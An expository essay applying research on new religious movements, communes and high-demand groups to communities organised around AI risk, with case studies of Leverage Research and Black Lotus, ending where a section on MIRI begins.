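# Group dynamics and insularity in communities organized around AI outcomes

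## What research on new religious movements and communes found

Since about 2000, several communities have formed around beliefs about where artificial intelligence (AI) will lead. Some members expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe unless people act in time, and they work to prevent it. Others expect abundance and want the technology sooner. The communities share some members and funding, and they often argue with one another.

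The rationalist community grew around the forum LessWrong and the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk. Its centre is Berkeley, California. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, and it became a main funder of AI safety work. The AI safety community includes the researchers, funders, campaigners and forum members who work to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. Many of them came through rationalism or effective altruism, but many did not. Staff at the leading AI companies, especially OpenAI and Anthropic, form communities of their own, since both firms offer recruits a mission as well as a salary. Protest groups such as PauseAI and Stop AI want governments to halt the most powerful systems. Accelerationists want AI to advance as fast as possible, and the best known belong to an online movement called effective accelerationism,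 or e/acc.

Critics, and occasionally members, have compared some of these communities to cults. Sociologists have studied small, intense groups with unusual beliefs for about a century, which provides evidence for testing the comparison, though nearly all of it concerns religions and communes. In *“New” New Religious Movements*, Mercer and Trothen applied the comparison to transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings radically through technology. They found prophets, quasi-sacred texts and stories of salvation, but also loose networks, conferences and think tanks in place of the firm boundaries and charismatic centre of a classic religious movement. They concluded that transhumanism probably does not qualify as an organised movement of that kind.

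### The dispute over the word "cult"

The Latin *cultus* meant the veneration of a god or saint, and archaeologists still use "cult" in that sense. Harvey (2025), in *Abuse in New Religious Movements*, links the word's hostile sense to Protestant writers of the mid-nineteenth century, who attacked Mormons, Spiritualists and others as heretics. The hostile sense reached the wider public in the 1960s, when young people in the West began to join unfamiliar religions and their families became alarmed.

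Researchers then split into two camps. Cultic studies drew on psychology and counselling, gave priority to former members' testimony, and relied on Robert Jay Lifton's 1961 account of "thought reform" among prisoners of war. The study of new religious movements, meaning recently founded religious or spiritual groups at the margin of their society, drew on sociology and history and did much of its fieldwork among current members. Its scholars objected to the word "cult" because they thought it prejudged questions that research should answer, implied that members had no will of their own, and had helped governments justify excessive force, as in the 1993 siege of the Branch Davidians at Waco, Texas.

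Ordinary readers hear "cult" as an accusation. In 2021, Thomas and Graham-Hyde collected more than 2,000 survey responses, which they reported in *'Cult' rhetoric in the twenty-first century* (2024). Respondents commonly used "cult" and "brainwashing" and considered both negative. They were more likely to consider "new religious movement" neutral, but less likely to use it. Jeffery Pfeifer showed in 1992 that when people hear a minority group described as a cult, they also make assumptions about it, such as that it uses brainwashing.

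Defenders of the word "cult" also have a case. They value its negative meaning because it warns people about manipulation and coercion, and they can apply it to a street gang as well as a church. Some former members find that it helps them name what happened to them. Avoiding the word also did not make sociologists neutral. Thomas and Graham-Hyde concede that their field long favoured the accounts of current members and treated critical former members as people with a grudge, although a group has its own reasons to look good to a visiting scholar.

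The term "high-demand group" came into use partly to avoid this dispute. It covers any group that demands much of its members' time, money, relationships and obedience, whatever the group believes. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, has published a narrower definition, which covers groups that are socially closed and doctrinally authoritarian. Both definitions shift attention from what people believe to what the group demands of them, which outsiders can investigate by finding out, for example, how many hours members work, who owns the house and whom members may criticise. Being high-demand is a matter of degree, and Harvey finds the label hard to pin down because in practice it often means little more than hours spent, a measure that would also include junior doctors.

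### Charisma, and the rules that replace it

The German sociologist Max Weber distinguished three grounds on which people accept a command as legitimate: law, custom and charisma. He defined charisma as a quality that leads others to treat a person as having "supernatural, superhuman, or at least specifically exceptional powers". Charismatic leaders therefore have authority only while followers believe in them, unlike officials, who keep their office after an occasional failure.

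Followers learn to see a leader as charismatic, and much of the teaching comes from people other than the leader. The sociologist Eileen Barker, who studied the Unification Church of the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon, used the term "charismatisation" for the process in which established members tell newcomers about the leader's gifts and newcomers learn to see them. Some of Moon's followers came to believe that he could rightly choose their work and their spouse. Barker thought two conditions made this process possible, a fairly closed environment with little outside influence and constant pressure from both leaders and peers. The inner circle matters at least as much as the leader. James Richardson, another sociologist, adds that followers sometimes rein in a leader who has done harm, and he warns against assuming that leaders are all-powerful and followers are passive.

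Weber also thought that charisma could not last in its pure form. Disciples need an income and a settled life, and the founder eventually dies. The group then has to find a successor through signs, the founder's choice, a vote of the inner circle or inheritance, or else attach the charisma to an office, so that whoever holds the office has the authority. Weber called this change routinization. Offices, salaries, written rules and procedures replace personal judgement. Growth also encourages this change, because a large organisation cannot depend on one person's decisions. Harvey notes that the death of the founder and the arrival of children born into the group have brought large changes to the Unification Church, the Church of Scientology and the Hare Krishna movement.

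Routinization is attractive to a group that hopes to correct its errors because members who disagree with a director can point to a rule, a board or a budget, which followers of a prophet cannot do. But rules protect members only as well as the people who apply them. The Catholic and Anglican churches, whose record on child abuse Harvey cites repeatedly, are among the most routinized bodies in the world, and clergy in both used the authority of their office to conceal harm much as a guru might use personal charisma.

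### What keeps members in

The American sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter studied why some nineteenth-century American utopian communities endured while others soon broke up, and explained the difference by members' commitment. *Commitment and Social Organization* (Kanter, 1968) distinguishes three kinds of commitment: continuance, which ties a person to a role in the group; cohesion, which ties them to other members; and control, which ties them to the group's norms. Two processes support each kind. Kanter called the last of these six processes "surrender" in the 1968 article and "transcendence" in her 1972 book, *Commitment and Community*.

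| Mechanism | What the group asks | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice | Give up something, such as alcohol, sex or comfort | Continuance: membership seems worth more to those who have paid for it |
| Investment | Put in property, money or years that nobody gets back | Continuance: leaving means a loss |
| Renunciation | Loosen ties to outsiders and to one's own family | Cohesion: fewer loyalties compete with the group |
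| Communion | Share work, meals, property and ritual | Cohesion: members feel themselves to be one body |
| Mortification | Submit to confession or criticism and shed a private identity | Control: self-respect comes to depend on the group's standards |
| Transcendence | Hand over judgement to a doctrine, a leader or a higher purpose | Control: the norms seem right in themselves |

The Shakers required celibacy, while the Oneida community in New York State abolished exclusive marriage. Although these rules look like opposites, both kept couples from becoming small rival communities within the larger one. According to the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society, Kanter found that the nuclear family is usually weak or absent where communal ideology is strong.

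Kanter's historical sample included 30 communes. She counted a commune as successful if it lasted 25 years, about a generation, and the successful ones generally used more of these mechanisms than the short-lived ones. Jonathan Andelson later pointed out that counting mechanisms doesn't measure how strong each one was, and that Kanter coded a commune as celibate if it had practised celibacy at any time. She also compared groups on either side of the 25-year line without testing whether communes with more mechanisms lasted longer. John Hall reanalyzed her data and found two routes to commitment, a shared ethnic background and a shared belief in otherworldly powers. Every commune in her sample that reached 25 years was religious, so the mechanisms may have kept those communes alive, or faith may have done so and also led them to adopt the mechanisms.

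*Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (Sosis and Bressler, 2003) tested whether costly signalling helps explain why some communes outlast others. Communes depend on shared labour, which attracts free riders. Somebody who only wants free meals is unlikely to give up drink, wear a uniform and hand over their savings to get them, so heavy demands should screen out the half-hearted. The study compared the constraints and rituals of 83 nineteenth-century American communes with how long each commune lasted. The more demanding religious communes lasted longer, but greater demands brought no such advantage to secular ones. A study of present-day groups points the same way. *Cost do not Explain Trust among Secular Groups* (2018) compared trust and cooperation in 11 secular groups, including four American student fraternities that ask a great deal of their members, and found that how much a group demanded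 did not explain trust.

Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge, two American sociologists of religion, offered one explanation for why faith makes the difference. Members of a religious commune expect their reward in the next life, so no disappointment in this one can count as final. A secular commune promises a better life here, and its members can see whether it has come. Communities with beliefs about AI fit neither description well. They expect a reward or disaster in the future, as a religion does, but they expect it on earth, so a predicted date can pass without it happening.

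The survival advantage of religious communes has become doubtful. Older studies consistently found one. Among 143 communes between 1776 and 1900, for example, 63 per cent of the religious ones reached ten years, compared with 17 per cent of the secular ones. But those studies mostly compared percentages without accounting for other differences between communes. *Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2006) traced which of 454 communes in a 1995 directory of American communities still existed in 2000. It found that 86 per cent of the religious communes had survived, against 78 per cent of the others, but the gap was not statistically significant in a regression that controlled for other differences among the 233 communes with full records. Communes were more likely to survive if they were larger, older or owned their land, and those that owned their land had about two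 and a half times the odds of survival of those that did not. Joining fees, income sharing, common meals and the presence of a recognised leader made no significant difference. The first three of these resemble what Kanter called investment and communion.

Five years is a short window, and Bader and colleagues left out 96 communes they could not trace, many of which had probably folded. Even so, the result suggests caution about attributing a group's survival to fervour alone, as some groups last because they own their building.

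Rubin, Willis and Ludwig (2019) argue in *Measuring Success in Intentional Communities* that survival is a poor measure of success, since a community may last for decades without doing what it set out to do. They wrote to more than 1,400 existing communities and kept 215 usable replies, usually from one representative each. Their 11-item scale of commitment mechanisms, such as vows, contracts and abstentions, had no relation to how satisfied the respondents were. Communities that described themselves as having no leader and equal members scored 0.88 points higher on a ten-point scale. Consensus voting by itself was not associated with a significantly higher score, which the researchers interpret as a sign that formal structure matters more than reported practice.

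All 13 items on the satisfaction scale concern how the community makes decisions, so the finding means only that people in communities without a boss approve of how their communities decide things. The full model explains about 11 per cent of the variation. The study cannot show that equal structures make a group last or make its decisions correct, but it does undercut the assumption that committed members are contented.

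Among communes of the 1960s and 1970s, Kanter also distinguished retreat communes, whose members mainly wanted to get away from society, from service communes, which stayed in touch with society and meant to improve it. The podcast Talking About Organizations, in its episode on her book, reports that service communes chose their members and projects more carefully and kept commitment up for much longer. Most of the AI communities fit the service type, since they want to change what governments and companies do and therefore have to deal with outsiders.

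### Joining, leaving and the case against brainwashing

For *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), Barker followed people who attended the Unification Church's residential workshops in Britain, where prospective members received lectures, company and a good deal of attention. Only a small minority joined, and most of those later left of their own accord. These findings count against newspaper descriptions of the workshops as brainwashing sessions, because a technique that overpowered the mind would have led most guests to join and most members to stay. Other studies of the period also found high turnover, and the brainwashing thesis has had little standing among sociologists of religion since.

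High turnover rules out an irresistible technique, but those who remained may still have been under pressure, and turnover is weak evidence about children, who never chose to join. Barker's critics in cultic studies have since adopted other terms, such as "undue influence" and "coercive control". British law already recognises coercive control between partners and family members. The CREST account treats "brainwashing" as discredited as a mechanism but occasionally useful as a figure of speech for what happens to a small core of long-serving members, whose commitment and obedience increase step by step until they interpret everything through the group's beliefs.

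According to the same account, joiners often say that ideals drew them. They heard that the world was going badly and that they could help make it better. Friendly personal contact also did much to bring them in. After a honeymoon period, newcomers begin to see the group more as it is. By then they have built up exit costs, meaning what they would lose by leaving. These come from investments inside the group, such as a spouse, a home or a job, and from sacrifices outside it, such as old friends and an abandoned career. Many people leave anyway.

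If doubters leave a group and believers stay, the group's average conviction rises even if no one has found a new argument. A visitor who meets only long-standing members will then see agreement that partly reflects who has left. The effect does not depend on religion and should appear wherever people with reservations can easily find something else to do.

### Loose scenes, splits and closed ears

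Most people who come into contact with an unusual belief never join a group. In 1972 the British sociologist Colin Campbell used the term "cultic milieu" for a society's underground of unorthodox ideas, including its magazines, lectures and bookshops and the seekers who move from one teaching to the next. Groups form within the milieu and dissolve back into it, while the milieu persists. This distinction affects comparisons with communities organized around AI outcomes. A forum with many thousands of readers is a milieu, while a dozen people who met there, share a house and its rent, and follow one teacher are a group, and what is true of that household may be quite untrue of the forum.

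Stark and Bainbridge classified these groups by how organised they are, using "cult" as a neutral technical term. An audience cult has almost no organisation, only people who read, listen or watch. In a client cult, people receive a service, sometimes for a fee, much as a patient sees a therapist, and otherwise live as before. A cult movement is a full organisation that tries to meet all its members' spiritual needs and usually expects them to belong to nothing else. One community can contain all three. A person may read essays online for years, then attend a paid workshop, then move to another city to live and work among fellow believers, and Kanter's mechanisms have little effect until that last step.

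Groups also undergo schisms, in which some members leave to found a rival that claims the same purpose. Roy Wallis, a British sociologist who wrote on Scientology, argued that the sources of legitimacy available to dissenters explain schisms better than the bitterness of the quarrel does. If one living person is the sole channel of truth, dissenters can leave but cannot plausibly claim to have the truth themselves. A rival can claim legitimacy more easily when authority can come from several places, such as a text that anybody may interpret or a gift that anybody may receive. On this view, a community whose authority rests on published arguments and a method open to all should split rather easily, with each faction accusing the other of having applied the method badly.

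How a community treats information is harder to see from outside than its splits and departures. The most useful distinction here comes from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who separated epistemic bubbles from echo chambers in a 2020 essay. In a bubble, members read and meet only one another, without anyone having planned it, so they don't hear outside voices. In an echo chamber, members hear outside voices but have already learned to distrust them. Good information from elsewhere bursts a bubble, but it may strengthen an echo chamber, because members have been warned that outsiders would say exactly this and each hostile article confirms the warning. Somebody who wants to leave an echo chamber therefore needs to find an outsider worth trusting before any facts can help.

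Nguyen does not fault trust itself, since nobody can check everything and everyone holds most beliefs because someone they trust holds them. More contact does not always help either. In some mathematical models of science, researchers who immediately share every result settle too early on a wrong answer. It takes some care to distinguish an echo chamber from a community with justified doubts about its critics, since critics are sometimes careless or ill-informed. It helps to ask whether members judge critics individually, after reading them, or dismiss a whole class of people in advance because of their motives.

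Insularity is the degree to which members get information, criticism, work and company only from one another. It can arise by either route, or innocently, when friends hire friends.

### The conditions in which groups do harm

Harvey's study is the fullest recent attempt to identify what makes abuse more likely. She began with about 200 movements flagged for allegations of abuse in the database of Inform, the charity on minority religions that Barker founded in 1988, and then looked closely at about fifty on which Inform held fuller records. From these cases and earlier theory, she identified six structural factors (isolation, leadership, the membership hierarchy, blurred boundaries, education and health care) and six cultural ones (certainty of the group's unique legitimacy, teachings on gender, teachings on sex, teachings on purity, punishments and pressures, and barriers to leaving). She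 insists that some combinations of these factors make abuse easier to commit, excuse or hide, but that the factors do not predict abuse and are not a checklist.

Several of these features have little to do with religion. "Blurred boundaries" is Harvey's term for a life in which work, housing, friendship, money and belief all depend on the same people. Someone in that position who complains about a superior may be complaining about an employer, a landlord and a friend's husband, and could lose a job, a home and a friendship. Isolation affects disclosure as well as daily life, because members who think outside agencies are hostile or ignorant report a problem internally if they report it at all, and an internal inquiry tends to protect the organisation. An inner circle is a further obstacle, since its members owe their standing to closeness with the leader and so have reason not to hear bad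 news.

The boarding schools of the Hare Krishna movement in the 1970s and 1980s show how such factors can combine to cause harm that nobody planned and that an outsider could hardly have predicted from the doctrine alone. The movement placed celibate men at the top of its spiritual order and regarded children as a hindrance to their parents' salvation. Work in the schools therefore had low status, and leaders sometimes assigned it as a punishment to adults who had missed their missionary targets. Staff were untrained and changed often, the parents lived elsewhere, and children suffered neglect and abuse. Around forty former pupils sued in 2000, and by 2008 the movement had paid $15 million in settlements and legal fees. It has since reformed its schools, though some survivors say it never held all the perpetrators to account.

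Outside pressure can make matters worse. Scholars who study violence in new religions describe a spiral in which a group withdraws, critics and officials take the withdrawal as proof of danger, and the group takes their reaction as proof of persecution. Harvey accepts that this happened at Jonestown, where more than 900 people died in 1978, and at Waco. She adds that both communities had become harmful to some of their members before the mass deaths.

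She selected movements because someone had alleged abuse in them, and much of her information came from the media. She did not compare these movements with similar ones free of such allegations, so nobody can tell from her list how often isolation, an inner circle and blurred boundaries occur together without harm.

### How far the comparison reaches

Commitment mechanisms are found in groups that few people consider sinister. Shoulders (1974), in *Commitment, Religiosity, and Alienation*, studied commitment in two Trappist monasteries, a Christian village, a Hindu group and a commune based on the principles of the psychologist B. F. Skinner. Basic military training strips recruits of their clothes, hair and first names, which is mortification in Kanter's sense. Start-ups ask for sacrifice through long hours at low pay, and for investment through shares that vest over several years, so that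 an employee who leaves early forfeits some of them. Finding these mechanisms in an AI laboratory or a shared house in Berkeley shows that the group has ways of retaining members, but establishing whether it harms them or distorts their judgement requires separate evidence.

The best-known cases are not representative of new religious movements. Scholars writing about violence in these movements focused repeatedly on six groups, including Jonestown, the Branch Davidians and Aum Shinrikyo, although the great majority of movements never turned violent. Even the classic studies of less extreme groups began with something unusual enough to attract an observer, such as the flying-saucer group in *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 study of a failed doomsday prophecy. Public testimony from former members is also unrepresentative. Thomas and Graham-Hyde report an estimate by Stephen Gregg and George Chryssides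 that roughly 0.23 per cent of former members in the United Kingdom publicly criticise their old movement. The rest may have had little to tell or preferred to keep it private.

The famous cases overstate the danger, but the survey data understate it, because the directory behind both modern commune studies lists only non-violent groups that let their members leave and that choose to be listed. No study covers the groups between these extremes well enough to give a rate of harm, which makes it hard to judge how worried to be about a particular group from its structure alone.

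Sociological research on charisma and the difficulty of leaving a group can help explain how members came to hold a belief, but not whether the belief is true. The Quakers, for example, began as a sect at odds with the society around them, with their own dress and speech and a rule against marrying out, yet they were among the first to organise against the slave trade. The research does help in judging how much weight to give a group's agreement. If five hundred people hold a view about AI because each has worked through the reasons, their agreement is fairly strong evidence for it. If they hold it because they all trust the same three people, an outsider has learned only what those three think, and still needs to examine their arguments using evidence about AI.

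## Leverage Research and Black Lotus, compared with groups that stayed healthy

Geoff Anders, an American philosopher, founded Leverage Research in 2011 and led it until the original organization broke up in 2019. The nonprofit developed alongside effective altruism and the rationalist community, recruited from both, and ran some of the first effective altruism conferences. Staff could work on almost anything they thought might improve the world. Recruiters mentioned AI as one possible subject, but most researchers decided early on that nobody could work on it safely. The case is therefore evidence about how people in these communities lived and worked together, but only indirect evidence about the effects of believing that AI may end the world.

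The fullest history is *The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0* (2026) by the journalist Lydia Laurenson, who interviewed Anders and a number of former staff and had the article professionally fact-checked. In a companion piece, *The Story Behind 'The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0'*, she explains that she is friends with many former staff, including one of her main sources, and has had spiritual experiences similar to theirs.

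### From Connection Theory to demons

Anders told Jaan Tallinn, a software billionaire who funded early effective altruism, that the world's worst problems persisted mainly because people lacked insight into human behaviour, and less because they lacked money or technology. Tallinn gave $100,000, and the investor Peter Thiel later gave several hundred thousand.

Anders expected to find the insight through Connection Theory, which he had drafted during his doctorate. According to the theory, people act to achieve basic goals, so a bad habit has a reason behind it, and someone who finds the belief that sustains the habit can remove the habit. To find the belief, researchers used "charting", drawing a person's beliefs and actions as boxes joined by arrows. They combined it with "belief reporting", in which the person resolved to tell the truth and then said what they "really" believed. They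 called removing unwanted behaviour "debugging".

Some staff found that charting helped. Nevin Freeman, an early employee, charted his discomfort at walking past strangers, traced it to beliefs about how society labels people creepy, and felt much calmer outdoors afterwards. A researcher with cluster headaches charted her beliefs about them in 2016 and told Laurenson eight years later that she no longer lost days to the pain.

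None of this involved a control group, and Anders argued that they could do without one. He asked a new colleague to imagine a pill that made him float off the ground for five minutes every time he took it, and then asked whether he would need a controlled trial to believe in it. Several staff concluded that they should look for effects so large that nobody would need a trial. The argument works for levitation, which has no ordinary explanation, but it works badly for feeling calmer after hours of a friend's attention or for a headache that eases over several years.

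*Research Deprioritizing External Communication* (Kaufman, 2022) lists two detailed critiques of Connection Theory by outsiders, from 2012 and 2014. The first critic found the evidence weak and at odds with much of what psychologists know. The second pointed out that Anders's paper counted as successes several predictions that most readers would call failures. By then Leverage had taken the paper off its website, and an employee replied that it was obsolete. Kaufman, who knew some of the founders, thinks staff stopped seeing publication as a source of useful feedback around this time and soon felt that outsiders lacked the background to judge them. Larissa Hesketh-Rowe, who joined Leverage after the break-up and wrote its official account in 2019, gives other reasons for the silence, saying that writing up results took time away from research and that some seemed dangerous to share.

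Starting in 2015, a funder with esoteric interests introduced staff to an energy healer and then to a teacher of "bodywork", a form of therapeutic touch. Researchers began to combine touch with charting. In 2017 Anders promised Thiel that Leverage would find or create ten "masters" of some discipline within three years. By the summer of 2018 the work was making people ill. On 4 July Emily Crotteau, one of the most skilled practitioners, called a meeting about safety and brought a list of symptoms that included headaches, fever and nausea. Her colleagues added panic attacks, paralysis and rashes. Crotteau wanted to slow down, and she says Anders rebuked her for making others less willing to experiment. Anders says he believed that she and her friends were trying to monopolise bodywork.

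"Demon" began as a metaphor for a mental process that might pass from one person to another through facial expressions and other subconscious signals. Some researchers came to take it literally, and others preferred the term "intention objects". In late 2018 several teams decided that the objects were contagious, and staff later called the months that followed the Intention War. The researcher Zoe Curzi described this period in a 2021 essay. Max Read, who quotes the essay in a 2025 newsletter, reports that her team held group sessions of two to six hours to find and remove a demon they believed a rival team had planted in them. In another passage, which Laurenson quotes, Curzi recalled months of "near constant terror at being mentally invaded".

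Freeman proposed that colleagues who thought they could read a person at a distance test this by standing on one side of a wall and saying whether anyone was on the other. They brought him examples instead, and he could always think of another way they might have got the information.

On 30 June 2019 Anders called the staff together, told them the project no longer fulfilled its function, and took their photographs down from the wall that displayed everyone's position. A forum user called Anonymoose (2019) reported that Leverage then announced on its website that its groups were splitting off to run their own projects. Hesketh-Rowe attributes the break-up to autonomous teams that had become hard to coordinate and did not all want central management. Anders told Laurenson that he decided on the break-up after talking with a leader of the psychology work who seemed worn down and miserable.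 Leverage Research is now a much smaller organisation that studies how young sciences develop.

Former colleagues dispute parts of Curzi's essay, including her description of "séances" and her belief that at least one person had a psychotic break. Laurenson spoke to the person she thought Curzi meant, who denies having had one. She found little evidence of such breaks, but people who knew the organisation still disagree about whether they happened. Leverage published a report on its internal inquiry in 2022. The report attributed many of the bad experiences to "a complex, emotionally intense, and unusual project" and to the difficulty of psychological self-improvement. Crotteau and her husband James Dama, another former researcher, took part in the inquiry and now consider it a whitewash.

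### Kanter's mechanisms at Leverage

Sacrifice is one of Kanter's six commitment mechanisms, and at Leverage it took a fairly ordinary form that a start-up might also ask for. In *Zoe Curzi’s Experience with Leverage Research*, a LessWrong discussion thread, a man who spent a couple of months there in 2014 recalled people working about 80 hours a week. Recruits in 2015 slept in a room of bunk beds they called the Barracks.

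Members committed their careers to Leverage. Dama left academic physics and moved across the country to join, and some foreign staff held visas that depended on their jobs. Cathleen, a former head of operations whom Kaufman quotes, wrote that the break-up hurt people who had relied on Leverage for their friends, livelihood, romantic prospects and reputation, which is nearly everything a person could lose by leaving a group.

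Members seem to have given up outside relationships without a general rule requiring it. Acquaintances noticed that people dropped out of sight after joining. During the Intention War, colleagues asked Tee Barnett to avoid a good friend because they thought he was passing on intention objects. Barnett refused and left his team. Rationalists outside the group also contributed to the isolation. Staff who went to parties had to defend or apologise for their employer, so they went to fewer.

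Communion was much stronger. *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*, an anonymous LessWrong post from September 2021, says perhaps half the members lived in the building Leverage ran. It also says that Anders had relationships with three women on the staff over ten years, and that its author had no reason to think they were non-consensual. Leverage also arranged meals, transport and post. A researcher could get work, therapy, friendship, romance, food and a home from one organisation, an extreme case of what Harvey calls blurred boundaries.

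Mortification is the closest match. According to the anonymous post, paid members were expected to have sessions with a "trainer" who judged their work and acted as their therapist. Leverage replied that it had never required anyone to do charting. Even so, an employee may find it hard to decline therapy from the person who judges their work.

The evidence on transcendence is mixed. The anonymous author describes a shared belief that only Leverage had a plan that could save the world, and that Anders was among its best theorists. Four men, including Anders, held the title of "master", which made them difficult to criticise. But staff disagreed widely about politics, religion and the demons, and teams set their own research agendas, so members had no settled doctrine to surrender to.

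Despite these demands, Leverage lasted about eight years in its original form. That fits Sosis and Bressler's finding that heavy demands did not help secular communes last, though one organisation is not enough to confirm it.

Two other features better explain why errors persisted. Teams kept their research secret from one another, so the steadier teams could not check the others, and the troubled ones began to suspect sabotage. Leverage was also reluctant to dismiss people, so it moved researchers who were a poor fit from team to team, including some whom the methods were harming and some who were harming others.

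### Black Lotus

For *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), Ozy Brennan interviewed ten people who had been close to rationalist groups, including Leverage, Black Lotus, and the Zizians, a splinter group linked to six deaths. Black Lotus was a camp at Burning Man, the annual festival in the Nevada desert. Its members used ideas from the role-playing game *Mage: the Ascension* to try to free themselves from social convention and take charge of their lives. Their leader, Brent Dill, whom Brennan describes as an alleged rapist, had much of his power over them because he supposedly understood these ideas best.

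Dill persuaded some members that he was a genius who would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed, which implied that they should spend whatever time, money and emotional energy his recovery required. His charisma rested on abilities he had yet to show, so no failure could disprove them. When a follower objected to something he had done, he asked several others for their opinion and sent whichever one agreed with him to talk to the objector, who then heard only Dill's side.

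One interviewee said that the camp produced beautiful experiences when Dill was away. Another had been stuck in a dead-end job for years until Dill put him in charge of building the camp, where he found that he could run a team of a dozen people well. On this account, most of the harm would have ended if Dill had left.

Brennan's interviewees from Leverage named no single wrongdoer. A trainer who broke somebody down in a six-hour debugging session might be unable to sleep because of panic attacks brought on by her own sessions. Anders had more power than the others. He decided how to respond to Crotteau's warning, made the promises to funders and eventually dissolved the organisation. But the worst sessions took place among colleagues who treated one another as they had been treated, so removing him would probably not have stopped them.

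### What the healthier groups did all day

Benton House, the first rationalist group house, was meant to attract talented young rationalists. Mike Blume arrived there depressed, lonely and unemployed. He got out of bed by reminding himself that the "lightcone", rationalist jargon for the whole future of the observable universe, depended on his learning to program. Like people at Leverage, he had a precarious life, a crowded house and the conviction that everything was at stake. Yet he became less depressed, learned to program, and now works as a programmer and gives to charities for AI safety and global health.

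Brennan asked interviewees what they had done from day to day. People from Benton House remembered learning to drive, getting a first programming job and helping someone immigrate. People in and around the troubled groups remembered conversations, including tense ten-hour ones about whether eating the last chip signalled an intention to let one's comrades down. Leverage's teams differed in the same way. The team that built Reserve, a cryptocurrency, stayed fairly normal, while colleagues saw more cult-like behavior in the teams that spent ten hours at a time debugging one another.

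A programmer can quickly find out whether code runs, but someone with a theory about a colleague's hidden motives has no such test, and the colleague may come to agree simply because the conversation has gone on so long. Brennan gives the example of a person who reports "really" not loving their partner and ends the relationship over a passing irritation.

Fear about AI can draw people into these conversations. Someone who expects human extinction, and thinks depression or procrastination keeps them from helping to prevent it, has a strong reason to try almost anything that might repair their mind. Many such people lack the skills for AI research or policy, and working on themselves is the only way they can still contribute.

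Besides external goals, Brennan's interviewees stressed contact with outsiders and having a secure alternative to the group. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows members of many dysfunctional groups, has seen some people have very good experiences and others very bad ones in the same organisation. She thinks much of the difference came from whether they felt secure enough to push back or leave.

### How well the explanation holds up

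Brennan's ten interviews covered several groups, so each group had only a few witnesses. Brennan is a rationalist, and the interviewees included former partners and the father of a friend of Brennan's child. These ties allowed frank conversations that a stranger would not have had, but they also limited who was asked. Everyone interviewed already knew how each group had ended when describing its daily life, and people who remember a disaster may remember the ten-hour arguments better than the ordinary routines.

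The direction of causation is also uncertain. Unhappy people may choose to study psychology, and a group may talk about itself because it is already in trouble. Dama's history is some evidence against the first possibility. He joined Leverage for a start-up incubator and moved to the psychology work full-time only when the incubator collapsed. His nightmares, which he had managed well enough to complete a doctorate, then got worse, and he still has panic attacks so severe that he cannot drive. But this is only one case, and he had been curious about the psychology from the beginning.

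Leverage also complicates each part of the explanation, because it had both an external goal and outside contact. The promise of ten masters in three years was a goal with a deadline, and Laurenson thinks the pressure to impress funders was one reason not to slow the bodywork down. A goal protects a group only if its members can learn from failure, and they learn very little from a demonstration that impresses a donor. The healer and the bodywork teacher both came from outside, but Leverage lacked outsiders with enough information to find mistakes and enough standing for staff to listen to them.

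Having secure job options elsewhere did not always help either. Several effective altruism organisations had tried to hire Crotteau before she chose Leverage. When she considered leaving in 2018, she stayed because she expected things to get very bad and would not abandon her colleagues. Kanter would have called this cohesion, which a better job offer does little to weaken.

Nobody knows how common such groups are. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen rationalist groups with very strange beliefs, some of which seem to have harmed no one. To calculate a rate, a researcher would need to know how many group houses, camps and small organisations the community has produced. In 2021 a commenter in the thread on Curzi's essay guessed in passing that there were about 50 small rationalist and effective altruist groups, but nobody has checked how many of them went wrong. To tell whether the rate is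 unusual, the researcher would also need the same figures for other groups, such as start-ups or meditation centres that attract people of the same age in the same expensive region. One of Brennan's interviewees suspects that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else, only more interesting to read about, and nothing published so far rules that out.

### Whether the beliefs did the damage

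Most of the people Brennan interviewed insisted that their group's beliefs were the core of the problem. Academic writers on coercive groups, by contrast, often treat beliefs as secondary, Brennan observes, and look for the harm in isolation, lost sleep or a manipulative leader. One former member of Black Lotus considered Dill's teaching the group's worst harm, worse than the sexual boundary violations or the pressure to take drugs. Dill taught that people act from hidden selfish motives, men mostly for sex and women mostly for resources, and the member needed a long time to trust anyone again.

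Barnett's experience at Leverage supports them. He compared the Intention War to a quarrel between someone who believes in germs and someone who does not. A person who believes that a colleague carries a contagious demon will see keeping away as a sensible precaution, whatever the colleague says. Many shared houses have gossip and tangled romances without anyone fearing infection through the mind, so living arrangements alone cannot explain what happened.

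But the beliefs affected people differently. Freeman still thinks his colleagues were investigating something real, and he went on to run Reserve. Other former staff stand by the research on intention objects. Several remember the early years, when Connection Theory was already in use, as happy ones. Interviewees may also prefer to say that they followed an argument to its conclusion than that lack of sleep wore them down, because rationalists admire "taking ideas seriously". Not all scholars treat beliefs as secondary, since Harvey's factors include a group's teachings.

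The evidence best fits the view that beliefs and living conditions each made the other more dangerous. A theory of demons gave staff a reason to avoid colleagues who doubted it, and the theory seemed more plausible with fewer doubters around. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew people at Leverage, says that rationalists who distrust ordinary experts often still "outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities." They then rely on neither the usual checks of science nor their own judgement.

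Brennan's advice to individuals does not depend on settling the dispute. Brennan advises people to keep work, housing and therapy separate, have friends outside the community, and choose activities in which they can tell whether they have succeeded. Before accepting what everyone around them believes, they should check the argument or ask somebody they did not meet through the group. Brennan also advises them to distrust long chains of abstract reasoning, especially those that end in permission to hurt someone, and to treat long, tense conversations about members' feelings as a warning sign if they crowd out the rest of life. Most people would lose little by taking these precautions if Brennan is wrong about the causes. The last precaution, to be careful about joining a high-demand group with nowhere else to go, is the hardest to follow, because people in that position often most need what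 such a group offers. Brennan therefore also asks other rationalists to stay in touch with friends in troubled groups and talk to them about ordinary things without making them defend the group.

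## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a founder's influence on research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Berkeley nonprofit that drew on the same community as Leverage Research. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it under another name in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. He wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible because he assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He then decided he was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment, the problem of getting such a system to pursue the goals people intend. The change corrected what he now considers a dangerous mistake, but it also meant that the institute's purpose depended on one man's judgement.

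### How essays built a community

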